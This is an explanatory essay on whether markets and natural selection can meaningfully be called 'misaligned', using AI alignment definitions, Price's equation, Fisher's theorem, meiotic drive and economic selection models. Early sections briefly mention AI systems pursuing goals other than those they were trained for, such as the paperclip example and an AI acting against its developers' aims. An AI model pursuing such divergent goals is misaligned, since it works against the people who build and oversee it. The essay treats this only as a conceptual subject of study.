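# Can Markets and Natural Selection Be Misaligned?

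## What it means to call a market or natural selection misaligned

In AI research, a system is aligned if what it does or aims at agrees with what people want from it, and misaligned otherwise. Writers also apply these terms to market competition and natural selection, which nobody designed as a whole. People who say "capitalism is misaligned" are usually objecting to the harm that the pursuit of profit does to others. People who say "evolution misaligned humans" mean that natural selection shaped humans by favoring whatever spread their genes, yet most humans do not try to have as many descendants as they can. Neither a market nor natural selection believes or intends anything, so it is not clear what either claim could mean.

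Evolution entered this discussion as an analogy for training AI. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue between the writers Jacob and TechneMarke, quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who argued that selecting apes for reproduction did not produce humans who pursue reproduction, and that an AI may likewise fail to acquire the goal its makers train it for. Critics of business instead used AI to describe companies and capitalism. In December 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligent machines reflected its own capitalism, as Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) reported. The novelist Charles Stross was calling corporations "slow AIs" that same month, according to Boing Boing (2017).

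### Four blanks to fill

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, start from a point of grammar. Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word owes an account of what has to fit and what it has to fit. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks for more: aligned for whom, to what degree and by what standard? For markets and natural selection these questions come down to four blanks. A speaker has to supply the thing under judgement, what that thing promotes, the standard it fails, and the person or group whose standard it is. (Degree matters too, since most verdicts of this kind are a matter of more or less.)

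"Capitalism is misaligned" leaves at least two of the four open, and writers fill them in very differently. In a passage quoted in the discussion thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang complained that society did nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good. The essay *Aligned to Whom* appears to reach the opposite verdict. It cites Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that the one social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, and concludes that capitalism is unusually precisely aligned, but to shareholders rather than customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might slowly erode human influence, describes large societal systems, including the economy, as "fairly aligned" because they broadly produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences.

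The three views mostly don't conflict. Chiang and the essayist may agree on all the facts, since Chiang measures firms against the public good and the essayist measures the system against shareholders' returns. Chiang and *Gradual Disempowerment* come closer to a real disagreement, because the public good and the satisfaction of human preferences are at least similar standards.

The evolution sentence is odder. Its grammatical subject is evolution, but the speaker is judging humans. Humans promote many things, such as good food, friendship, music, and sex with contraception, and the standard they fail is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The last blank, for who holds the standard, is hard to fill because natural selection does not hold standards. A biologist could adopt fitness as a standard,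 but then the sentence would only mean that humans fail a biologist's standard, which is a less alarming claim.

One can also reverse the comparison and judge natural selection by a human standard. It spreads the genes of parasites that blind children as readily as any others, and humans would prefer that it did not. Hardly anyone means this by "evolution misaligned humans", but this reading has the same form as "capitalism is misaligned".

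| Claim | Thing under judgement | What it promotes | Standard | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang's complaint | Facebook, Amazon | their own corporate goals | the public good | the public's |
| *Aligned to Whom* (verdict: aligned) | capitalism | profit | profit | shareholders' |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (verdict: fairly aligned) | economy, culture, states | the outcomes they reward | satisfied preferences | people's in general |
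| "Evolution misaligned humans", as usually meant | human beings | food, sex, friendship and much else | inclusive genetic fitness | unclear |
| The same sentence turned round | natural selection | the spread of genes | human welfare | people's in general |

Calling a market misaligned usually means something different from calling natural selection misaligned. Critics of capitalism usually accept that firms pursue exactly what the market rewards, and object to what that is. The usual claim about evolution is that organisms have stopped pursuing what natural selection favoured, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

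### The working vocabulary

A selection process produces variants and keeps or multiplies some more than others, with or without anyone directing it. Natural selection is undirected and acts on living things. When an antibiotic reaches a colony of bacteria, the few resistant cells survive and divide, and their descendants soon make up the colony. Market competition selects among firms in a similar way. If two bakeries open on the same street and one makes bread more cheaply, the other may close.

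The selection criterion is the property that a variant's survival or multiplication depends on. For the bakeries, it is profit. Good bread helps a bakery only as far as customers will pay for it, and underpaying the staff would help just as much if it added the same profit.

An optimizer is any process that reliably pushes its surroundings towards states that rank high on some measure. The process need not represent that measure. For example, the colony moves towards resistance although nothing in the dish represents resistance. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, replying to Chiang in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), described evolution as an optimizer for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money, and politics for electability.

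An agent does more than optimize. It represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its picture of the world to further them, like a baker who stocks up on flour because he expects it to become more expensive. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) similarly says that philosophers require an agent's behaviour to be directed at a goal, to cause things to happen, and to come from an intention to reach the goal. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TechneMarke gives an example of an optimizer that isn't an agent in this sense. A program that searches for computer-chip layouts with little signal delay will reliably find layouts far better than random ones, but it makes no plans for anything beyond the chip. People disagree about exactly where the line between optimizers and agents falls.

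An evaluator is a person or group whose standard we use to judge a process's results. If a town council wants every household to be able to afford fresh bread, the council is an evaluator and affordable bread is its target. Affordability is hard to measure, so the council counts loaves sold as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target. If the council then pays bakers a subsidy per loaf, they will probably make many small loaves. A Goodhart divergence, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the gap that opens between proxy and target when reward or selection acts on the proxy.

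### Alignment by motive and alignment by result

Whether a market is even a candidate for the word depends on which of two families of definition one picks.

Motivational definitions of alignment concern what a system is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has defined alignment this way since 2018, and in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) he said that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. By this definition, a baker who sincerely wants to feed the town is aligned with it even if a bad sack of flour makes the bread poison half the residents.

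Christiano added that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. His example suggests he meant that it is trying to do something else: he described an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, so the two work at cross purposes. On this reading, a process that isn't trying to do anything, such as a landslide, is neither aligned nor misaligned, though his definition taken literally would make it misaligned.

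Other definitions assume less about a system's psychology. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith reserves the term for unintended behaviour that stems from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung counts a model as aligned if its goals, its values or the objective function it optimizes correspond to what its designers wanted. Because it includes the objective function (the quantity that a program is set up to maximize), Dung's definition would cover systems with no inner life, but it still depends on what designers wanted, and natural selection has no designers.

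LaCroix's definition of the alignment problem has the same limit. He borrows from economics the relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out, and he defines the alignment problem as one that arises from such delegation. At a stretch, voters and legislators have delegated the supply of bread to the market, but nobody has delegated anything to natural selection.

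Under outcome-based definitions, a system is aligned if its effects meet a standard. One example is impact alignment, defined in Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which an agent has if it takes no actions that we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Although Hubinger's definition refers to an agent, we can apply it without looking inside one. His definition of intent alignment is a hybrid, under which we judge the results a system would produce if it perfectly pursued the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. An observer could infer such an objective for a bakery chain, and possibly for a whole market, but whether it would be the market's own objective or only a convenient description is a further question.

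Jha and colleagues identify three ideals called alignment, two of which are relevant here. Under one, an AI system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people actually use it. A recommendation system can be misaligned in this sense even if it maximizes clicks exactly as its designers wished. Under the other, which comes from researchers worried about AI taking control, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Without its reference to AI, this second definition covers every optimizer whose results an evaluator dislikes.

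The word "optimizes" excludes accidents. An earthquake may flatten the bakery, but it is not directed towards that result, and if the owner rebuilds with thicker walls, the next earthquake will not adapt to get around them. In a competitive market, by contrast, if one way of cutting costs is closed off, some firm will usually find another.

The two families differ on ordinary cases. A baker who cares only about money but keeps the whole town in cheap bread is aligned by result and not by motive, while the reverse is true of someone who means well but poisons people. When researchers talk about aligning institutions, readers have to work out which family they are drawing on. One example is the subtitle of *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "co-aligning" AI and institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the economy as fairly aligned, which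 is clearly a claim about results.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Worse, unless someone specifies the intention beforehand, a critic can call almost any bad result unintended afterward. He imagines an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and people are generally pleased with it. If Transformers later do severe damage, a test based only on outcomes would retroactively classify the AI as misaligned. Großmann wants evaluators to set the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

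For an AI, the target can come from its developers' stated intentions. A gene pool has no developers, and a market has at most some legislators with mixed motives, so in practice evaluators have to use their own standard. They can still judge markets and natural selection by their outcomes, but they have to fix the standard in advance, rather than follow the common habit of calling a result they dislike misalignment and supplying the standard later.

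### Three positions

On one view, calling a market or natural selection misaligned is a category mistake, because only something with goals can be misaligned. Anyone who accepts the narrower reading of Christiano's definition is already close to this view. Its strictness is a merit, but its defenders have two things to explain. First, critics of capitalism are clearly complaining about something, so defenders must say what the complaint is if it isn't misalignment. Second, markets are full of agents, such as bakers, managers and shareholders, who all try to do things. Defenders must therefore argue that this doesn't make the market as a whole an agent that tries to do things.

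On a second view the sentences are literally true, or at least literally true or false, of any optimizer once the speaker names a standard. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* takes this line in spirit: its author treats AI alignment as a special case of a larger alignment problem built into capitalism. Jacob, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, gives the view some mathematics. He regards both evolution and the human brain as optimizers, each with a utility function, that is, a rule that assigns a score to every possible state of the world. Write E(w) for evolution's score of state w and B(w) for the brain's. The degree of alignment between them could then be the dot product of the two functions:

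alignment = Σ E(w) · B(w), summed over all states w

The sum is large when both functions give high scores to the same states, and it shrinks or turns negative as their scores diverge. Jacob concedes that nobody can compute this sum directly, and that it would mean little without a scale to compare it with. He also thinks the evidence shows that humanity has been well aligned with evolution so far, so a person can take the sentence literally without believing it.

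The worry about the literal view is that it takes so little for something to count as misaligned. The bacteria in the dish are optimized for resistance, and the patient would rather they weren't, so antibiotic resistance is a case of misalignment. Some people will readily accept that, but others will feel that the word has lost whatever made it worth borrowing from AI research.

The remaining view is that the sentences are shorthand for a different relation, which needs its own name. TechneMarke reached this view during the dialogue. He first argued that humans are misaligned with evolution, then decided that this could not be quite right, because evolution is not an agent with goals about the future. He therefore distinguishes two relations. In selection-misalignment, a process selects strongly for X and produces an agent that pursues something other than X. In values-misalignment, one agent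 makes another whose goals conflict with the maker's. An AI that acts against its developers' aims would be values-misaligned with them. TechneMarke holds that humans are selection-misaligned with the process that produced them, and that no form of evolution can be a party to values-misalignment.

The new term fits the sentence about evolution closely, as he intended, but it fits the one about capitalism badly. A firm that pursues profit in a market that selects for profit is about as selection-aligned as anything could be, yet Chiang's complaint about Facebook and Amazon still applies. If "capitalism is misaligned" is shorthand, it must be shorthand for some other relation.

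## What natural selection increases and whether that is an objective

TechneMarke's notion of selection-misalignment requires a process that selects strongly for some X, so anyone who applies it to evolution needs to say what X is. The usual answer is fitness. Biologists agree on the arithmetic of how selection changes a population, but they have argued for decades about whether selection maximizes anything, and some philosophers doubt that it selects *for* anything.

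### One round of selection

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. For example, a population might consist of four wildflowers that fertilize themselves, two of them 10 cm tall and two 20 cm. Seedlings grow to the height of their parent. The tall plants catch more light and leave three surviving seedlings each, while the short ones leave one each. After the parents die, six tall plants and two short ones remain, and the average height has risen from 15 cm to 17.5 cm.

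In the early 1970s George Price, an American chemist who had moved into evolutionary theory, worked out a general way to keep accounts of such changes. One form of his equation is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

In this equation, z is the value of a trait in one parent (here, its height) and w is the parent's fitness, defined as the number of offspring it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in average height from one generation to the next. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing it by the average fitness gives the contribution of selection. For the wildflowers, the covariance is 5 and the average fitness is 2, which gives the rise of 2.5 cm.

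The last term is the contribution of transmission. Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E(wΔz) averages that difference over all parents, weighting each by its number of offspring. It is zero for the wildflowers because the seedlings match their parents. If poor soil made every seedling 1 cm shorter than its parent, the term would be −2, and the average height would rise by only 1.5 cm. This term also includes the effects of mutation and biased inheritance.

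Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions of its terms and predicts nothing. He reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner thinks the remark is useful to a child who doesn't know the rules, and that the equation is useful in the same way, as a definition of selection. But the identity holds whether a population is thriving or dying, so it can't show that selection improves anything.

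### Fisher's theorem and average fitness

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a result that looks much stronger, his fundamental theorem of natural selection. As Gardner (2017) states it in *The purpose of adaptation*, the increase in average fitness ascribable to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. (Strictly, it is the additive genetic variance, the part that comes from summing the average effects of each individual's genes.) A variance appears because the trait we follow is fitness itself, and the covariance of fitness with its own heritable part is a variance. A variance is never negative, and many biologists took the theorem to mean that average fitness always rises under selection.

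The catch is in the word "ascribable". A population's average fitness depends on how common each gene is and on the average effect each gene has on fitness. Write p for the frequencies and b for the effects. The whole change over a generation then splits exactly into two parts, as in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*:

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

The dots mean that the two quantities are multiplied for each gene and the results added up, and p′ stands for the new frequencies. Fisher's theorem covers only b·Δp, the change we would see if every gene kept the effect it had at the start. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to what he called deterioration of the environment, and this part can be negative and larger in size than b·Δp.

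Fisher knew this perfectly well. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a neglected formula that comes ten pages after the theorem in Fisher's book:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is average fitness, which Fisher measured as the birth rate minus the death rate. W is the gain the theorem describes, D is the loss from a worsening environment, and M/C, where C is a constant, allows for crowding. No population grows forever, so M must stay near zero most of the time, however much selection there is. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, Fisher also thought that the evolution of other species probably worsened a species' environment more than climate did.

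A population can worsen its own surroundings as well. In an example of Gardner's, selfish individuals do better than their peers, so selfishness spreads. The theorem covers this part of the change in average fitness, which is positive. But everyone now has more selfish neighbours, which lowers everyone's fitness, and on balance average fitness falls. Similarly, in a forest, a plant that grows a trunk takes light from its neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, the advantage is gone, but they all still have to grow the wood and have less left over for fruit.

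Gardner doesn't see this as a defect, because the theorem isolates the part of the change that explains adaptation. It also correctly predicts more selfishness, whereas a biologist who expected average fitness to rise would predict less. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects to how Fisher's defenders divide up the causes. A gene's average effect often depends on how common it and other genes are, and selection changes how common they are. The harm that selfish neighbours do is therefore also a result of selection, even if Fisher counts it as "environment". Against the weaker claim that selection would raise average fitness if gene effects stayed constant, Birch argues that in these cases selection cannot act without changing those effects.

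On whether selection reliably pushes populations towards higher average fitness, Birch seems to me to have a decisive case.

 

Average fitness rises in simple models where mating is random, only one gene is involved, and the gene's effect on survival doesn't depend on how common it is. Without those assumptions, average fitness may not rise. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which it falls. This can happen because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helps a parent may harm offspring that inherit it with different genes.

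### A gene that spreads while survival falls

Average fitness can also fall because inheritance is biased. Normally, a parent with two versions of a gene passes each to half of its eggs or sperm. A hypothetical version D gets into 90% of the eggs or sperm of anyone with one copy, male or female, and kills anyone with two copies before they can breed.

Let q be D's share of all the eggs and sperm in the population. If mating is random, a fraction q² of offspring have two copies and die, and a fraction 2q(1 − q) have one copy and live. The survivors make up 1 − q² of the total, so D's share in the next generation is:

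q′ = 0.9 × 2q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = 2(0.9)q / (1 + q)

When D is rare, hardly any individuals have two copies, so D's share grows by almost 80% per generation. Growth stops when 1 + q equals 1.8, that is, when D's share is 80%. At that point, 64% of all offspring die.

| Generation | D's share of eggs and sperm | Offspring that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 15% | 98% |
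| 10 | 66% | 57% |
| Long run | 80% | 36% |

The Price equation helps show why D spreads. Let z be the fraction of an individual's two gene copies that are D. The covariance term is −q²(1 − q), which is negative because organisms with more D are more likely to die. The transmission term is 0.8q(1 − q), which is positive and outweighs the covariance term until q reaches 0.8. Selection among organisms therefore works against D throughout, and D spreads only because its copies outcompete the alternative inside organisms that carry both. Biologists call this meiotic drive and commonly treat it as selection among genes. What selection increases here depends on whether we consider genes or organisms.

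House mice have a real gene complex of this kind, the t-haplotype, which is a variant of a long stretch of chromosome 17. Males with one copy typically pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, while females with one copy pass it to about half. Some of its genes impair all of a male's sperm, but another protects the sperm that carry the t-haplotype. In many versions, embryos with two copies die, and in others, males with two copies are sterile. If we repeat the calculation for a lethal version that males pass to 90% of their offspring and females to half, two-thirds of adults carry it and a fifth of embryos die. Wild mice carry it much less often than that. One proposed reason is that carriers' sperm compete poorly when a female has mated with several males.

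Natural selection can drive a population to extinction. Suppose a male's Y chromosome gets into all his sperm, so that he has only sons. While females are plentiful, he has as many offspring as any other male, but all of them inherit his Y chromosome instead of the usual half. This Y chromosome spreads, females become scarcer, and it still outcompetes the ordinary Y until no females are left. The biologist W. D. Hamilton analysed this case in 1967, and in the 1970s the geneticist Terrence Lyttle engineered a similar chromosome in fruit flies and used it to wipe out caged populations.

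### The case for an objective

Mice and flies are nevertheless very well built, and biologists have had great success by asking what their features are for. To study how long a bird should search one bush before moving to the next, a researcher works out which policy would bring in the most food and then watches what birds do. Gardner defends this as a method because researchers can use it without believing that organisms are perfect, and when a prediction fails badly, they have usually missed something about the animal. But it only works if biologists know what organisms are supposed to be good at.

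Gardner concludes that organisms appear designed to maximize their inclusive fitness. Their own reproductive success is too narrow a measure, because a gene can also spread by making its carriers help relatives who probably have the same gene. An organism's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive success, minus whatever part is due to the behaviour of others, plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. For example, an animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more loses 1 and gains ½ × 3, a net gain of half an offspring. Because inclusive fitness counts only the effects of an organism's own behaviour, the organism could in principle maximize it.

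Grafen has tried to turn this appearance into a theorem. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002) extends the Price equation to include how an organism's features, its surroundings and luck determine how many of its eggs or sperm succeed. Grafen then proves that, within certain limits, every such model has a matching optimization program, the mathematics economists use to describe a decision-maker choosing among options to maximize some quantity. If every organism already has the best features available, selection changes no gene frequencies and no available variant could spread. If organisms differ in how well they do, genes become more or less common according to how well their carriers do by the quantity being maximized, which Grafen identifies with fitness.

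The limits are severe, and Grafen acknowledges them. He assumes that inheritance is fair, which rules out D and the t-haplotype, and that an organism's success doesn't depend on what others are like, which rules out the forest. He intended the 2002 paper as a first step towards harder cases. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, he also denies that fitness maximization is what physicists call a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction as a system changes. So the best-known defender of fitness maximization doesn't claim that populations always evolve towards higher fitness.

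Birch doubts that the links establish any biologically important principle of maximization. One difficulty is illustrated by sickle-cell disease. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, but when two of them have children, some children inherit two copies and get the disease, and others inherit none and lack the protection. In a malarial region the population settles at a mixture in which many people are far from the best available state. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such mixtures to temporary stops on a streetcar line, because a mutation may eventually get round the genetic obstacle and let the population move on. Birch accepts that this can happen, but it depends on mutations turning up and on the environment staying the same for long enough. He would rather look for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, and then check whether those conditions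 held for a particular trait.

Wilson, in his review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, reports that Okasha reaches a similar conclusion and distinguishes treating organisms as agents from treating natural selection itself as one. This distinction limits what Grafen could show even if he succeeded completely. A cactus may have spines as if it wanted to keep grazers off, but this would be an apparent goal of the cactus and would not imply that the process that produced it has a goal.

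### Whether fitness is the target or the measure

The biggest problem for the claim that natural selection maximizes fitness is frequency dependence, where a variant's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, argues that it is implausible that such selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness. The usual fallback is to claim that each organism does the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This fits the forest well, since a plant without a trunk would die in the shade. But Birch notes that average fitness at a Nash equilibrium is rarely at its maximum and is sometimes at its minimum.

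Outside forces also change environments. Most peppered moths in England were light until factory soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then became common because they were harder for birds to see. When the air got cleaner, light moths became the majority again. In 2023, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, concluded from cases like this that evolution has no constant target. It selects for some traits and later against them, and fitness measures how strongly it selects.

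He supports this with an imaginary breeder who likes light moths. Each copy of the gene for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. Sotala says the breeder is optimizing for lightness, and that it would be odd to describe her as optimizing for fitness. The two numbers show how much she favours lightness. Any trait she chose would have had the highest fitness, by definition. The equations stay the same if birds do the choosing instead.

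The equations do stay the same, but the explanation changes. The breeder's taste is fixed and determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, the favoured colour changes because survival and reproduction have come to depend on a different colour. Asking which moths would survive and breed would have correctly predicted what happened in England when the soot came, whereas assuming that selection was for lightness would not. This is presumably why Gardner is comfortable calling fitness the target of selection.

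Still, Sotala is right that "selection favours whatever reproduces best" holds in every environment because it doesn't specify which trait that will be. Fitness is a useful name for natural selection's criterion as long as nobody mistakes it for a trait, like dark wings, that selection has been increasing all along.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and denied that natural selection can select for particular traits. He argued this in the *London Review of Books* in 2007 and again in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini.

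Polar bears are white, and they also match their surroundings. In the Arctic the two traits always occur together, so every bear that survived because of one also had the other. Fodor concluded that there is no fact about which trait selection was for, and that explanations relying on such facts fail. We could ask a breeder which trait she had in mind, but natural selection has no mind. A law of nature might also separate the traits, by settling how white bears would fare somewhere green. Fodor thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and where it lives.

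An earlier example from Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) suggests a reply. Sober describes a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because a ball's size causes it to fall through. If the small balls were painted red, they would still reach the bottom. The toy therefore selects for size rather than colour, even though it has no mind.

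Ned Block and Philip Kitcher answered Fodor along the same lines in the *Boston Review* in 2010. A claim about what selection is for is a claim about causes, and traits that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. A white bear on dark ground would alarm seals, while a dark bear there would not. So bears were selected for matching their surroundings, and whiteness helped only because it matched snow. An investigator can establish that a spark started a fire, and that the spark's colour was irrelevant, without any general law about what starts fires. This counts against Fodor if he insists that claims about what would have happened need laws behind them.

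Some pairs of traits may be so closely connected that no experiment, even an imaginary one, could separate them. There may then be no fact about which trait selection was for, but it is hard to think of a biological explanation that this would weaken.

Sober's distinction keeps "selection for" usable by giving it a purely causal meaning, so it doesn't support the idea that selection has a purpose. It also supports Sotala's position a little. Dark moths left more young in sooty woods because birds overlooked them. Their higher fitness summarizes that advantage and didn't help cause it.

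### A direction without a ranking

Biologists can often work out which variant is becoming more common if they know which variants exist, how they pass on their traits, and what their present surroundings are. This direction of change is real, and it can last for a long time if the surroundings stay the same. But for natural selection to have an objective, even in the thin sense in which an optimizer has one, it would also have to reliably increase some score assigned to states of the population.

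Certain bacteria show why there is no such score in general. One strain makes a toxin along with the antidote to it. A second makes only the antidote, and a third makes neither. The toxic strain kills the third strain and replaces it. The antidote-only strain then outgrows the toxic one, because it saves the cost of making toxin. Once the toxin has gone, the antidote is a waste too, so the strain that makes neither outgrows the antidote-only strain, and the toxic strain can invade again. If every replacement raised the score, each strain would have to score higher than itself. (A score that simply went up with the date would avoid the contradiction, but by that standard every process is an optimizer.)

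Grafen points out that Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that any one character increases for longer than a generation, because the genetic score that rises in one generation may weight the genes differently from the score that rises in the next.

This matters for Jacob's formula for alignment, which assumed that evolution has a utility function. For a colony under a steady dose of antibiotic, one could write something like a utility function, with higher values for more resistance. For the three strains, no function of the population's make-up works as one. The gene D spreads when its frequency is 1% because of what it does to eggs and sperm in that generation. The 64% of offspring that will die when its frequency reaches 80% have no effect on whether it spreads.

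## What markets select for and what their prices maximize

Natural selection does not consistently increase any general measure, but people often say that "the market optimizes". The phrase conflates selection among firms by profit with allocation by prices. In allocation by prices, people and firms use prices to decide what to make, buy and sell, and their decisions determine who gets what. Either mechanism can operate without the other. The price of bread could still rise after a bad harvest in a town where no bakery ever closed, and bakeries could still go bankrupt if the council fixed the price of bread.

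### Survival by profit

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that this made no sense as a guide to action, because nobody knows in advance what a decision will bring. If one plan has a higher average profit but might ruin the firm, and another is safer but earns less on average, neither plan clearly "maximizes profit". Alchian proposed to look at survival instead. Firms that make a positive profit survive, whether they got it by calculation, habit or luck. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, even if all of them fall well short of the best possible performance.

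He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be a day later, although none of them chose sensibly. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller changes route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used few workers relative to their machinery now have lower costs than the others, so over time they make up more of the survivors, and the industry adjusts to the higher wage even if no firm does.

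Luck can also produce very long runs of success. In an example that Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have had no special skill. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

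Alchian believed that business success depended on more than luck. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and sometimes they stumble on something better by copying it badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. But he doubted that trial and error would lead firms to the best possible policy, because they might have to do worse before they could do better. Similarly, a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the heap.

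Three years later, Milton Friedman drew the bolder conclusion that economists can assume firms maximize profit, whatever businesspeople say about how they make decisions. He argued that businesses prosper and expand if they happen to act as a well-informed profit maximizer would, while others lose resources. But a firm can outcompete its rivals without maximizing profit. Selection works only on the firms that exist, so if none of them maximizes profit, selection cannot favor one that does.

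The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that he built simple models of an industry and found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a survey of later research, describes a model by Winter and Richard Nelson in which Friedman's argument does hold. Prices stay fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. The firm with the highest return then grows fastest and comes to dominate, but this may take a long time. If two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything, one that earns 10% a year will take a century to become about six times the size of one that earns 8%.

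Friedman's argument is harder to defend when profits depend on chance. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, which the survey also covers, owners decide each year how much of a firm's earnings to leave in the firm and how much to pay themselves. Owners who want the largest expected stream of payments, with earlier payments counting for more, cap the firm's reserves. A long enough run of bad years will then bankrupt the firm, and such a run is likely to come eventually. An owner who leaves more cash in the firm makes less from it but keeps it alive longer, so selection works against the firms that Friedman expected to survive.

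### When efficient firms lose

Prices in a real market change, and they depend partly on which firms have the money to produce. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that cannot borrow and can buy materials only with what they earned in the previous period. Part of Friedman's claim holds in this model, because if two firms' owners are equally patient and one firm's return is consistently lower, that firm disappears. But the industry as a whole doesn't necessarily become efficient.

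In one of their examples, four firms turn the same material into two goods that buyers want to use together. The goods could be clay cups and saucers.

| Firm | Crates of cups from a tonne of clay | Crates of saucers from the same tonne |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An efficient industry would not include C or D, because A and B together can make more from the same amount of clay. If A gets 26% of a tonne of clay and B gets the rest, they make 0.3 crates of cups and 0.76 crates of saucers. From a tonne of clay, D makes the same number of cups but only 0.7 crates of saucers.

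But when A has a lot of money it makes too many cups, and since a cup is not much use without a saucer, the price of cups collapses. A makes a loss and can't afford much clay in the next period. B then makes too many saucers, and the same thing happens to B. If buyers care enough about having equal numbers of cups and saucers, these swings continue forever. Blume and Easley found that if buyers care even more, only C and D survive.

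C and D win because they make a more even mix and so lose less when one price collapses. At one setting of the model where only C and D remain, the capital share of a newcomer using B's method would rise by 80% in one period and fall by 69% in the next, a net loss of almost half. D's share rises by 34% and falls by 26%, which leaves it about where it started. In another simulation, a newcomer using A's method began with a third of all the capital and lost it. But if A and B merged, the merged firm could divide the clay sensibly and would drive out C and D.

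This is frequency dependence again, as with the three strains of bacteria. Nelson and Winter had already noticed that the ranking of business methods by profit might change with market conditions. Like "selection favours whatever reproduces best", "selection favours the more profitable firm" therefore doesn't specify which one that will be.

### Which investors survive

A possible remedy is a market in which firms can raise money from investors. If all investors foresaw returns correctly, none would back a firm about to make a loss. Blume and Easley point out that there would then be no selection, because bad firms would never open. If investors disagree, some will back bad firms, and whether those firms survive depends on which investors keep their money.

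A simple betting market shows how selection among investors can reward accuracy without anyone having to know who is right. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Ann believes this, while Ben thinks the coin is fair. Each round, they bet all their wealth against each other, and each divides it between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. Every head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and every tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If they start with equal wealth, then after 100 tosses with 60 heads Ann has about 7.5 times as much as Ben, and the market odds are close to the ones she believes in.

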